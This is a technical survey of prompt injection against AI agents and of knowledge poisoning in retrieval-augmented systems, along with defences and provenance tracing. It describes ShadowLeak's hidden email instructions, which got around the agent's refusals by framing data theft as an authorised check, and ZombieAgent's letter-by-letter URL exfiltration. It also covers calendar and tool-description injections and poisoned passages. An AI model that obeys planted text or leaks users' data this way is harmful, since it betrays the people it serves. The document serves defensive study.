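Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT in which an agent reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how a single email could make this agent leak data from the rest of the mailbox.

The email contained instructions in tiny or white-on-white text, which a person wouldn't notice but the model would read. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, these instructions directed the agent to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and open a web page with those details in its URL. The agent refused the first, blunt versions. Radware's researchers then presented the request as an authorised step in a personnel check and told the agent to keep trying. A simple version worked about half the time and the final one worked in every repeated test, though Radware doesn't give the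 number of tests.

The data left through the agent's own browsing tool, which ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, because earlier attacks had used images. Radware saw no comparable restriction on the pages that the agent could open. The user's employer couldn't have blocked or noticed the leak with its own network monitoring, since the data never crossed its network.

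Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT could open a web address only if it left the address exactly as it had found it, so it could no longer add a name or password, even if an email instructed it to.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around this rule. The attacker's email listed prebuilt web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for the space. The agent spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. It never altered an address, and no single address contained the secret, but the attacker could reconstruct the text from the order of the visits.

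A little arithmetic shows why such a leak is hard to block. If the agent can choose among n addresses and makes k visits, the attacker can learn up to

k · log₂ n

bits of information. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, n is 37, so each visit reveals up to 5.2 bits and a nine-character name takes nine visits. Cutting the list to two addresses would only slow the attacker down, since the same name would then take 47 visits. A filter that examines each address separately will find nothing wrong, because the information is in the agent's choices.

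Radware also made the attack last beyond one conversation. ChatGPT can save notes about a user in a memory and read them in later chats. OpenAI had blocked the use of memory in a chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but a chat could still use memory first and the connected service afterwards. A file the user shared could therefore plant a rule in memory telling ChatGPT to read the attacker's email and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message, which brought the attacker's text into every new chat. In another demonstration, the researchers altered a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice without sending any data out.

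OpenAI received the report on 26 September 2025 and fixed the flaw on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the agent may no longer open links from emails unless the links are already publicly known. This makes it harder for an attacker to supply a private set of addresses that each stand for a character. OpenAI has also described a check called Safe Url, which tries to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

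Some data could still leak under these rules. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, recommends that the agent also avoid visiting the same address twice in a session, but says a limited leak would still be possible. The post also warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and might release features without it. Anthropic has had similar problems with Claude. Willison reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the restrictions on Claude's web-fetching tool, whose design against such leaks had impressed Willison. Another attack on Claude sent the data out through a file upload.

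### The Gemini calendar invitation

Google's Gemini leaked private data without sending a request to an outside website. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the security firm Miggo sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini a routine question about her schedule. Gemini then read the relevant calendar entries, including Miggo's invitation, and followed the instructions. It summarised the user's private meetings and wrote the summary into the description of a new event.

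The new event exposed the data to the attacker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attacker could see the event in some enterprise configurations, whereas TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reports that Gemini added the attacker to it directly. Google has since patched the flaw, according to OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026).

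A filter on web addresses would not have helped here. Google also could not simply have removed the tool, because people expect a calendar assistant to create events. The same call is harmless when it books a dentist's appointment but leaks data when it copies private meetings into an event that an outsider can read. The harness can distinguish the two only if it tracks where the event's text came from and checks who will be able to see it.

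### Tool poisoning

An attacker can also hide instructions in the descriptions of the model's tools, which are part of its context. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for such attacks and warned that MCP applications from several major providers were susceptible.

Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated an attack on WhatsApp users. An agent had access to two MCP servers. One was trustworthy and let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The attacker controlled the other, which at first offered a harmless tool. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced it with a malicious one designed to manipulate how the agent used WhatsApp.

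The attacker's server needed no access to WhatsApp, because the trusted server supplied both the private messages and a way to send them out. MCP's separation between servers doesn't help when the model reads the tool descriptions from all of them together. The malicious tool doesn't have to run, since its description can influence the model's calls to other tools.

An application could save each description when the user approves it and ask again if the text changes. That would catch the switch in the WhatsApp attack, but not a description that was malicious from the beginning, unless the user read it carefully enough to notice.

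### Evidence from outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the Gemini attack were demonstrations by security researchers. Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from searches for planted instructions on public websites, and finding an instruction doesn't show that any agent followed it.

The largest of these searches is Google's, from April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that Google scanned the archive for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Google found many of these, often in research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

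Most of the genuine injections looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Some pages tried to make an AI assistant delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought such a simple injection was unlikely to succeed. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* also quotes a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a relative increase, so the number of such pages may still be small.

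In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which presents ten injections from live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. These are more clearly criminal than most of what Google found. But Forcepoint was looking for attacks, so its ten examples can't show how common such attacks are.

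A month earlier, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described 22 techniques for building injections into web pages. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that one case, which Unit 42 considered the first of its kind, involved evading an AI system that reviews advertisements.

Web searches probably miss the most serious attempts. Google left out social media, and Common Crawl doesn't contain private mailboxes or calendars, where EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Gemini attack began. A search for known patterns also tends to overlook an injection that reads like an ordinary office email.

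Laboratory tests show that a hidden instruction can work very reliably against an unprotected system. In August 2026, Gibney tested an email summariser that had no safeguards, using success criteria fixed in advance, and the hidden instruction worked in every run (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). This result doesn't show how often commercial assistants fail, because their developers add safeguards.

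*Compositional Threat Analysis* found no known case of EchoLeak being used against customers and no evidence of a ShadowLeak campaign. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims would have had trouble noticing either attack, because ShadowLeak sent its data from OpenAI's servers and the EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it. Outsiders therefore depend largely on Microsoft and OpenAI to search their own records and report what they find.

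## Poisoned documents in a retrieval corpus

An attacker can poison a retrieval corpus with false facts as well as hidden instructions. Suppose someone edits the company wiki so that it gives parental leave as six weeks, while the staff handbook gives sixteen. An employee asks the assistant about her leave, the retriever returns the edited page, and the assistant tells her six weeks. The page contains no command, so separating instructions from data doesn't help. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto et al., 2026) describes planted text of this kind as encoding "a false fact, not an instruction".

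Knowledge poisoning can also deliver instructions, and some attacks use planted documents to make the system refuse to answer. False statements are harder to defend against than instructions in one respect, because developers can try to train a model to ignore commands in retrieved text, but the model has to use the facts there for RAG to work.

### PoisonedRAG

The founding work on this attack is by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. They derived two conditions that a planted passage has to meet:

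- Retrieval condition: the retriever includes the passage among the k passages it returns for the target question.
- Generation condition: the model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the passage.

In symbols, let D be the honest corpus, Γ the set of planted passages, q the question and r the attacker's answer. A passage p in Γ should satisfy

p ∈ Top_k(q, D ∪ Γ) and M(q, p) = r,

where Top_k stands for the retriever and M for the model. The generation condition is about p alone. If the model also reads honest passages, it may still answer correctly, so meeting both conditions makes success likely but not certain.

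The conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a convincing false statement might use different words from the question and rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. One makes the passage resemble the question, and the other states the false answer in the style of an ordinary article. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the planted text reports that Tim Cook has left Apple to take the job.

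The attacker in this study can add passages to the corpus but can't read it or query the model. In the weaker of two settings, the attacker also doesn't know which retriever the system uses. Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three question-answering datasets, each with between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. They chose 100 target questions per dataset and planted five passages for each question. The next table shows how often Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer, for the two-part passage and for simpler texts.

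| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Meaningless characters optimised for retrieval | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| False statement alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| Both parts together | 97% | 99% | 91% |

Texts that met only the retrieval condition almost never worked. False statements alone did well on HotpotQA because they were similar enough to the questions for the retriever to return them nearly every time. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned only about half of these statements, and adding the question-like part roughly doubled that share. Across all eight models tested, the two-part attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time when the attacker didn't know the retriever.

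Under the same condition, the attack also succeeded in at least 94% of cases against a chatbot whose corpus held 21 million Wikipedia passages. Two forms of RAG that assess retrieved passages before using them reduced the success rate only to between 73% and 87%. An agent that could search several times during a task gave the attacker's answer in 52% to 72% of cases.

These high rates depend partly on a setting that favored the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model often read only the attacker's text. When the retriever returned more than five passages, the results included legitimate ones and the success rate fell.

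Poisoned passages can still determine the answer when they are a minority of those retrieved. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) placed a single poisoned passage among ten and got the attacker's answer in 37% to 80% of cases on short-answer questions. Bin Munir and colleagues planted five poisoned passages per question and retrieved 50 passages, and the attack succeeded 67%, 87% and 64% of the time on the same three datasets that Zou and colleagues used. Many of the other 45 passages may have contained little information about the question.

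Later attacks, such as the one in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), are designed to use only one planted passage per question. The one-document attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a document stating that the facts have recently changed and that several sources agree on the new version. In ordinary RAG, the number of passages supporting an answer doesn't determine the model's output, because the model reads all the passages together and one can discredit the rest by calling them out of date.

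Laboratory tests also tend to store each planted text whole, whereas chunking in a real system may split it. *Confundo* (2026) reports that even slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. It also describes a generator trained to write poisoned text that survives such processing, so chunking and rephrasing offer only limited protection.

### From one question to many

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the question in advance. That is realistic for a popular question such as who runs a company, but people phrase most questions in ways nobody can predict. Researchers have therefore turned to poison that works on a whole family of future questions, for example all questions about one medicine. The attacker then wants to maximise

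E_q [ 1( M(q, Top_k(q, D ∪ Γ)) = r_q ) ],

where E_q averages over the questions that users might ask, r_q is the attacker's preferred answer to question q, and 1(…) is one if the model gives that answer and zero otherwise. For PoisonedRAG, the average runs over a fixed list of known questions.

A family of questions is harder to target than a single question because a passage that closely resembles one will resemble the others less. An attacker can instead tie the poison to a trigger. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines this as an attack in which the attacker picks certain tokens and any query containing them activates the attack. If the trigger is a politician's name, for instance, the attacker needn't guess the rest of the question.

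Other attacks target a whole topic. Topic-FlipRAG edits documents to bias the system's answers to many questions about a controversial subject towards one side. GASLITE uses the embedding model's gradients to rank the attacker's text higher for unseen questions about a concept. UniC-RAG groups many questions into clusters and optimises a small set of texts to cover them all. *MIRAGE* (2025) assumes no knowledge of user questions. According to Xu and colleagues, it invents personas, generates questions they might ask, and writes poisoned text for those questions.

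It is less clear how well such poisoned documents work on new questions. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (October 2026) argues that earlier topic-level attacks may miss differently worded questions because they build their documents from a preset list of questions on the topic. It also points out that many attacks are optimised for exact search, while large systems use approximate search. Its own attack targets HNSW, a widely used index that finds similar vectors by moving through a graph of neighbours.

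Few defences address this change of target. Xu and colleagues sorted 135 studies of RAG security, published up to the end of April 2026, by whether the target is fixed beforehand or consists of unknown future queries or records. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 deal with unknown targets, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers do. Six of those 31 attacks extract private text from a corpus, and the other 25 mostly concern what the system answers or does. Both defences protect confidentiality, so the survey includes no defence designed mainly to keep answers correct across a family of future questions.

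Existing defences may still work, since a filter or a vote runs on every question, whether or not the attacker foresaw it. But researchers have mostly measured them on attacks aimed at questions the attacker knew in advance, and poisoned documents written for a whole topic may look different. Tests of these defences should also measure the combined effect across answers, since an attack might push hundreds of answers in the same direction while leaving each one defensible. Only one of the survey's 15 evaluation papers centres on unknown targets, and it is about extracting a corpus, not changing answers.

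A language model did much of the screening before experts chose the final papers, and Xu and colleagues caution against reading the counts as exact measurements of the field. But the gap between 31 and 2 is large enough that it would remain even if quite a few papers were misclassified.

### Filtering suspicious passages

A filter removes retrieved passages that look planted before the model reads them. The simplest filters flag odd text. Perplexity, for instance, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and garbled text scores high. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity couldn't separate their planted passages from legitimate ones without also flagging a large share of the legitimate ones, because a language model had written the false statements in fluent English. Removing exact duplicates had no effect. Rewording the user's question before the search helped a little, lowering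 attack success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, but a reworded question usually still resembles the planted passage.

FilterRAG, by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looks for signs of the two-part construction. A small language model reads the question with one retrieved passage and drafts an answer. The filter then counts how often words from the question and the draft answer, or words close to them in meaning, occur in the passage:

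density = (occurrences of those words in the passage) / (number of different words in the passage).

A planted passage with 30 different words, in which such words occur 12 times, would have a density of 0.4. A genuine encyclopedia passage with 80 different words and 8 such occurrences would have a density of 0.1. FilterRAG discards every passage at or above a threshold, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove only the planted one.

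The threshold is difficult to choose, as Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge, because a high value lets poison through and a low value removes legitimate text. A company FAQ entry that repeats the question and answers it in one line could easily look like poison. Their second version, ML-FilterRAG, trains a classifier on density and other features, including perplexity. The classifier learns from passages labelled as legitimate or poisoned, so it may not recognise an attack built differently from those in its training data. Edemacu and colleagues report accuracy close to that of the original RAG systems, but they designed and tested both filters against PoisonedRAG.

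TRIS combines three checks. The first embeds the retrieved passages again with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. An overlap check then compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if they match too closely. Finally, a consistency check has a language model answer the question from its own knowledge and judge each passage against that answer. TRIS drops a passage that strongly contradicts the model unless there is evidence of a legitimate update. By default, this slower check runs only when the other two disagree.

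With the default settings, attack success fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy mostly recovered, though on HotpotQA it stayed 16 points below its level without an attack. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, and Bin Munir and colleagues think the consistency check discarded some of the unpoisoned passages.

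Bin Munir and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and paraphrases the question instead of repeating it. The overlap check caught almost nothing, although the planted passages ranked about as high as before, and attack success on Natural Questions rose to 32%. Running the consistency check on every passage cut this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per query, which is too slow for most interactive products. They didn't test attackers who also know the second embedding model or the filter's thresholds, and they call this the most important gap in their evaluation.

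The consistency check depends on what the model learned in training. It can reject a false claim about who runs OpenAI if the model learned the right answer, but it can't help with questions about a particular company's parental leave rules, which are the kind people build RAG systems to answer. It may also reject a true passage about something that changed after training.

Xu and colleagues observe that recent attacks produce fluent text that fits the surrounding corpus, while many defences still assume that poisoned text is unusual or poorly supported. Attackers can optimise their text to evade filters that rely on these signs, and few of the surveyed defences were tested against attackers who knew the design. The survey recommends signals that are harder to imitate, such as where a document came from or how it behaves across many queries.

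### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang and colleagues propose RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much any passage can influence the answer rather than trying to recognise poisoned ones. The model answers the question several times, each time with only one passage (or a small group of passages) in its context, and ordinary code then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer based on it, but it can't make the model distrust the others, because the model never sees them together.

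For example, a model might answer a multiple-choice question ten times, using a different retrieved passage each time. If six answers are right, two agree on the same wrong option and the other two are split between other options, the right answer wins by six votes to two.

| Passages the attacker replaces | Votes for the right answer, at worst | Votes for the runner-up, at worst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
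| 0 | 6 | 2 | Right answer wins |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Right answer wins |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Wrong answer wins |

Each replacement can take a vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so it narrows the lead by up to two votes. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against c replacements whenever

a − b > 2c.

The lead here is four, which exceeds two but not four. The calculation doesn't depend on what the planted passages contain, so it holds against an attacker who knows the whole system and can put any text in them, including instructions.

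Xiang and colleagues use a slightly less strict rule when attackers add passages without altering existing ones. If c new passages enter the top ten, they push out the c lowest-ranked honest passages. The certificate counts the votes of the remaining honest passages and requires a lead greater than c. In the example, if two added passages push out two scattered votes, the right answer still leads six to two and the result is safe. If they push out two right votes, the lead is four to two and the certificate fails.

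Free text is harder to count because the same answer can appear as different strings, such as "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG's keyword method, one of two it offers for free text, extracts the important words and phrases from each separate answer, counts each one at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without the passages. If a keyword has to appear in two answers, one planted passage can't add a name to the keywords unless the model also mentioned that name when answering from another passage.

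To certify an answer, the researchers sort the keywords by their counts in the honest answers. Some have enough support to survive any attack of the given size, and others have too little to survive even with the attacker's help. The attacker can only control whether the keywords in between survive. The certification program runs the model on every combination of these keywords and takes the worst answer as the guarantee. If there are more than about 15 of them, it certifies nothing.

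The other method combines the answers while the model writes them. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token for each passage separately, and the program adds up each token's probabilities. One passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so a token with a large enough lead stays ahead whatever the planted passages contain.

The table gives results for two small open models with ten retrieved passages, tested on 100 questions from each dataset. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the proof guarantees a correct answer when one passage is planted.

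| Task | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

The certificate does well where answers are easy to count, but elsewhere it covers only about half of the correct answers. An uncertified answer may still survive actual attacks. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the system with poisoned passages and injected instructions, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time. But those attacks were not the worst possible ones, so the certified figure is the safer basis for a decision.

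Certification here tests the method before deployment. It requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest, so a user can't use it to check whether the answer she receives is guaranteed. Answering from each passage separately also works poorly for questions that need facts from more than one passage. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone can answer where the film's director was born. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones.

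### What later certificates guarantee

Two defences try to avoid running the main model many times, and they prove different things from RobustRAG. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the embeddings of the retrieved passages, and *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal states of a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors.

| Defence | What the proof guarantees | Main assumptions | Cost |
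|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A minimum quality for the answer to a given question | A known limit on planted passages; enough agreement among honest ones | 1.16 to 3.65 times the usual response time |
| PRA-RAG | A limit on how far poison moves the combined embedding | More than half of all subsets of passages are clean | Embedding and comparing many subsets |
| RAGSentinel | A context without planted passages | Fewer than half of the passages are planted; honest ones agree; planted ones stand apart | One encoder run per passage and one more for the question; one run of the main model |

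PRA-RAG forms every possible subset of a fixed size from the retrieved passages and represents each as a point in space. It then finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these points, that contains more than half of them. The subset at the centre supplies the combined embedding that goes to the model. A few planted passages can't move this ball very far as long as most subsets contain none of them. With K passages, c of them planted, and subsets of size n, the condition is

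C(K − c, n) > ½ C(K, n),

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K.

This is stricter than requiring more than half of the passages to be clean. Eight passages give 56 subsets of three. One planted passage leaves 35 clean subsets, which is more than half, but two leave only 20. Larger subsets make the condition harder to meet. If two passages out of ten are planted, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 triples are. Larger subsets also require much more computation, since 20 passages in subsets of five give 15,504 points and about 120 million pairs to compare. Tan and colleagues suggest sampling subsets at random in such cases.

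The theorem limits the angle between the combined embeddings with and without poison. The computable version of this limit is three times the radius of a suitably enlarged ball. If that radius exceeds 60 degrees, the limit exceeds 180 degrees and rules out nothing. Even a small angle doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because two sentences that differ only in a name or a number can have very similar embeddings. The paper is also inconsistent about whether clean and planted passages must be separated in space. It states that the method doesn't require strict separation, but later relies on a separability assumption to argue that the centre of the ball belongs to a clean subset. The test results are separate from the proof and are evidence only about the attacks tried. On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, attack success was 1% and accuracy was 71%.

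RAGSentinel feeds its encoder the question alone, then the question with each passage, and records how each passage shifts the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, so the remainder should reflect each passage's particular claim. Genuine passages that support the same answer should then point in similar directions, while planted ones should be outliers. The program finds a robust centre, the point with the smallest total distance to the passages, and keeps up to half of them, preferring those that best match the centre and their neighbours.

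This procedure provably removes all the poison if honest passages agree closely and every planted passage differs from every honest one by a large enough angle. Its practical value depends largely on the second condition, and Quan and colleagues say they don't claim that every false document will meet it. For example, a passage that gives leave as six weeks and one that gives it as sixteen might produce very similar states, in which case the theorem would not apply.

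In the tests with adaptive attacks, the attacker knew the algorithm but couldn't query the encoder or see its internal states. This attacker is weaker than the one RobustRAG's proof allows. The encoder can be an openly available model, so an attacker might guess which one a company uses and practise attacks on a copy. A further test should give the attacker a copy of the encoder.

### When poison outnumbers honest evidence

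All three certificates fail when planted passages outnumber the honest ones that support the right answer, and a better algorithm of the same kind couldn't avoid this. In RobustRAG's tests, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

Suppose five honest passages support answer A and five planted passages support answer B. The same ten texts could appear if B were true, honest people had written the B passages, and an attacker had written the A passages. A method that reads only these texts would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. With six planted passages and four honest ones, a method that follows the majority gives the attacker's answer, but following the minority instead would give the wrong answer whenever most passages were honest.

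Xiang and colleagues distinguish honest passages that help to answer the question from honest ones that contain nothing relevant, because only the helpful ones count towards the majority. If the top ten include one useful passage, eight irrelevant ones and one planted one, the evidence is tied, even though 90% of the passages are honest. A majority is therefore more reliable in web search, where many independent sites repeat a well-known fact. A company's parental leave rule may appear only once, in the handbook, so a single false wiki page can create a tie.

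Retrieving more passages can add support from unpoisoned text, but in RobustRAG's tests the gains were smaller beyond ten passages, since lower-ranked passages tend to be less relevant. The attacker can also plant more text. A limit on planted documents does not cap the number of planted passages, because a false report, like the long EchoLeak email, may be split into many chunks, and several of them could rank near the top for the same question. A system could give each document or author one vote, but it would need reliable records of who wrote what and a way to stop one person from posing as several.

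The model's own knowledge can sometimes break the tie, as in TRIS, and so can a trustworthy record that the handbook came from the personnel department and the wiki page from an anonymous editor. Developers can also keep doubtful documents out of the corpus or remove them after an attack. Researchers have studied these corpus defences much less, and only 4 of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues classify work mainly on the corpus.

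## Recording where retrieved text came from and who may read it

When the staff handbook and an edited wiki page disagree about parental leave, it helps to know who wrote each. If the wiki page turns out to be false, the company also needs to know which answers it affected. Both require provenance, a record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in "producing, influencing, or delivering" a piece of data. Its data model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a wiki page. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears responsibility for an entity or activity,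 and here the word covers people, organisations and ordinary software as well as language models. Four statements can describe a chunk of the edited page:

- Used(splitting, page version 12)
- WasGeneratedBy(chunk 7, splitting)
- WasDerivedFrom(chunk 7, page version 12)
- WasAttributedTo(page version 12, guest account)

The derivation needs its own statement because using an input doesn't prove that the output derives from it. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the finished painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a model may receive ten chunks and base its answer on two.

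### Citation, support, influence and truth

Suppose the assistant tells an employee that she can take six weeks of leave and links to the handbook. Provenance records can show that both the handbook and the wiki page were in the context, but four other questions remain.

| Question | In this example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Citation: which source does the answer name? | The handbook | Read the answer |
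| Support: does a source bear the answer out? | The wiki page does; the handbook gives sixteen weeks | Compare the texts |
| Influence: did a source change the output? | Without the wiki page, the model answers sixteen | Remove the source and run the model again |
| Truth: is the answer correct? | No | Ask the personnel department |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records of agent runs, distinguishes execution provenance from evidence tracing. Execution provenance is a graph of the whole run, including the texts, the tool calls and the links between them. Evidence tracing keeps the links that show whether a text supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim or action, or supplied some of its content. It omits links that show only what caused a step or how the run used a text. Two quite different runs can therefore have the same evidence links,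 so those links alone are not enough to reconstruct a run.

A text can cause an action without supporting it. Suppose an agent reads a web page and saves a note that all reports should also go to an outside address. A week later, the user asks the agent to send a report to her manager, and the agent adds the outside address. The note caused the agent to add the address, so it belongs in the execution provenance. But it is not evidence that the user wanted a stranger to receive her report. Evidence tracing would list the note at most as a possible source of the address, and would not record it as support for sending the report there.

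The links also differ in reliability. The harness can log which chunks it put in the context. Influence usually has to be inferred, for instance by removing a chunk and running the model again. Citations are the model's own claims about what it used. Wang and colleagues consider such claims the weakest kind of link, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use. The same applies to the reasons a model gives for its actions.

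### What to record at each stage

The record ideally starts with a digital signature. The personnel department signs the handbook with a secret key, and the ingestion program uses the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. Most documents have no signature, but the program can still record the account that uploaded the file or the website that served it.

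At ingestion, the program computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. It stores the hash with the author, the time, the version and a list of who may read the document. Each chunk needs its own identifier, a reference to the parent document, its start and end positions in that document, and the parent's author and reader list. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends preserving provenance through embedding, reranking and summarisation, and notes that current vector databases often store little information about trust.

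For each question, the system should log who asked it, which chunks the retriever returned, which of them reached the model, and their exact text. It should also log the model's version and settings, which are needed to repeat the run. Because the log contains copies of private passages, it needs the same reader restrictions as the documents.

The harness usually puts a source mark beside each chunk in the context so that the model can cite it. A chunk planted by an attacker can contain a fake mark that attributes it to a trusted source, such as a handbook, so the harness should keep the true list of sources outside the context. After the model answers, ordinary code can check that every cited chunk is on that list and that every quotation appears in the chunk cited for it. Checking whether a chunk supports the answer is harder, because that requires comparing what the two texts mean.

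*Beyond Training* (2026) rates retrieval and citation logging as deployable now and lists products from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It notes that models generate the citations and that the logs have no cryptographic protection against tampering.

### After a poisoned page is found

Suppose the company discovers on 20 March that a guest account changed the leave page on 3 March. An investigator can follow the recorded links from that version of the page to everything that used it, directly or indirectly. The numbers in the table are invented.

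| What the investigator looks up | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of the altered version | 3 chunks | Delete them and their vectors; restore the old version |
| Runs with one of these chunks in the context | 25 answers | Run them again without the chunks |
| Text saved during those runs | 2 memory notes and a summary on the wiki | Delete the notes; rebuild the summary from clean sources |
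| Later runs that used the notes or the summary | 6 more answers | Run them again as well |
| Tool calls in all these runs | 1 email to a payroll firm | Have a person send a correction |
| Other edits by the guest account | 4 pages | Review them |

The list of 31 answers is probably too long, because some of the runs will have retrieved the page without drawing on it. If 12 answers change when the company repeats the runs without the page, it should contact those 12 employees first. Language models can also give different answers to the same input by chance, so it is better to repeat each run several times, with and without the page.

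The list may also be too short. A planted chunk can push a legitimate one off the retriever's list, and the reranker may then drop the planted chunk, so the model reads neither. An investigator can find such cases only if the system logs the retriever's full list as well as the final context.

Memory notes are easy to overlook because the agent wrote them itself. If the company deletes the page but leaves the notes, the false rule will keep appearing in later sessions. The lifecycle survey lists verifiable deletion of memories as an open problem.

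### Tracing a bad answer back to its source

Often the company learns of a wrong answer first and then has to find the page responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics as the first system for this. The process starts when a user reports a question and its wrong answer. RAGForensics retrieves the five passages closest to the question and has a language model judge whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. It removes the passages the model flags, retrieves again, and stops once it has five that the model judges harmless.

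In tests with three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the passages correctly. It also did well against two attacks designed to fool the judge, one of which added a sentence claiming that the passage leads to the right answer. Both attacks added fixed text rather than adaptively searching for text that would fool the judge.

A wrong answer may also be the model's own mistake. RAGForensics therefore asks the question again after removing the suspicious passages, and if the same wrong answer comes back, it reports that there was no attack. This test is reliable only if the earlier search found the planted passages. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, a follow-up by the same group, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed between 61% and 80% of the planted passages on Natural Questions, because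 instructions in the passages misled the judging model. After the clean-up, the attacks still succeeded 68% to 93% of the time, so an operator who relied on the test would often have blamed the model.

Their new system, RAGOrigin, ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and runs the model on successive batches of five passages. It stops when half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. If only the first batch produces it, the search ends after ten passages. If the first two do, it continues to twenty. Each passage u in this range then gets a score,

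RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3,

where ES is the similarity of the passage's vector to the question's, SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC how well it can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin first puts the three measures on a common scale. A clustering algorithm then splits the passages into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

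In the main tests, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of harmless passages and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones, including those in the refusal attacks. It took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight GPUs. However, the clustering always produces a higher-scoring group, even if nobody has planted any passages.

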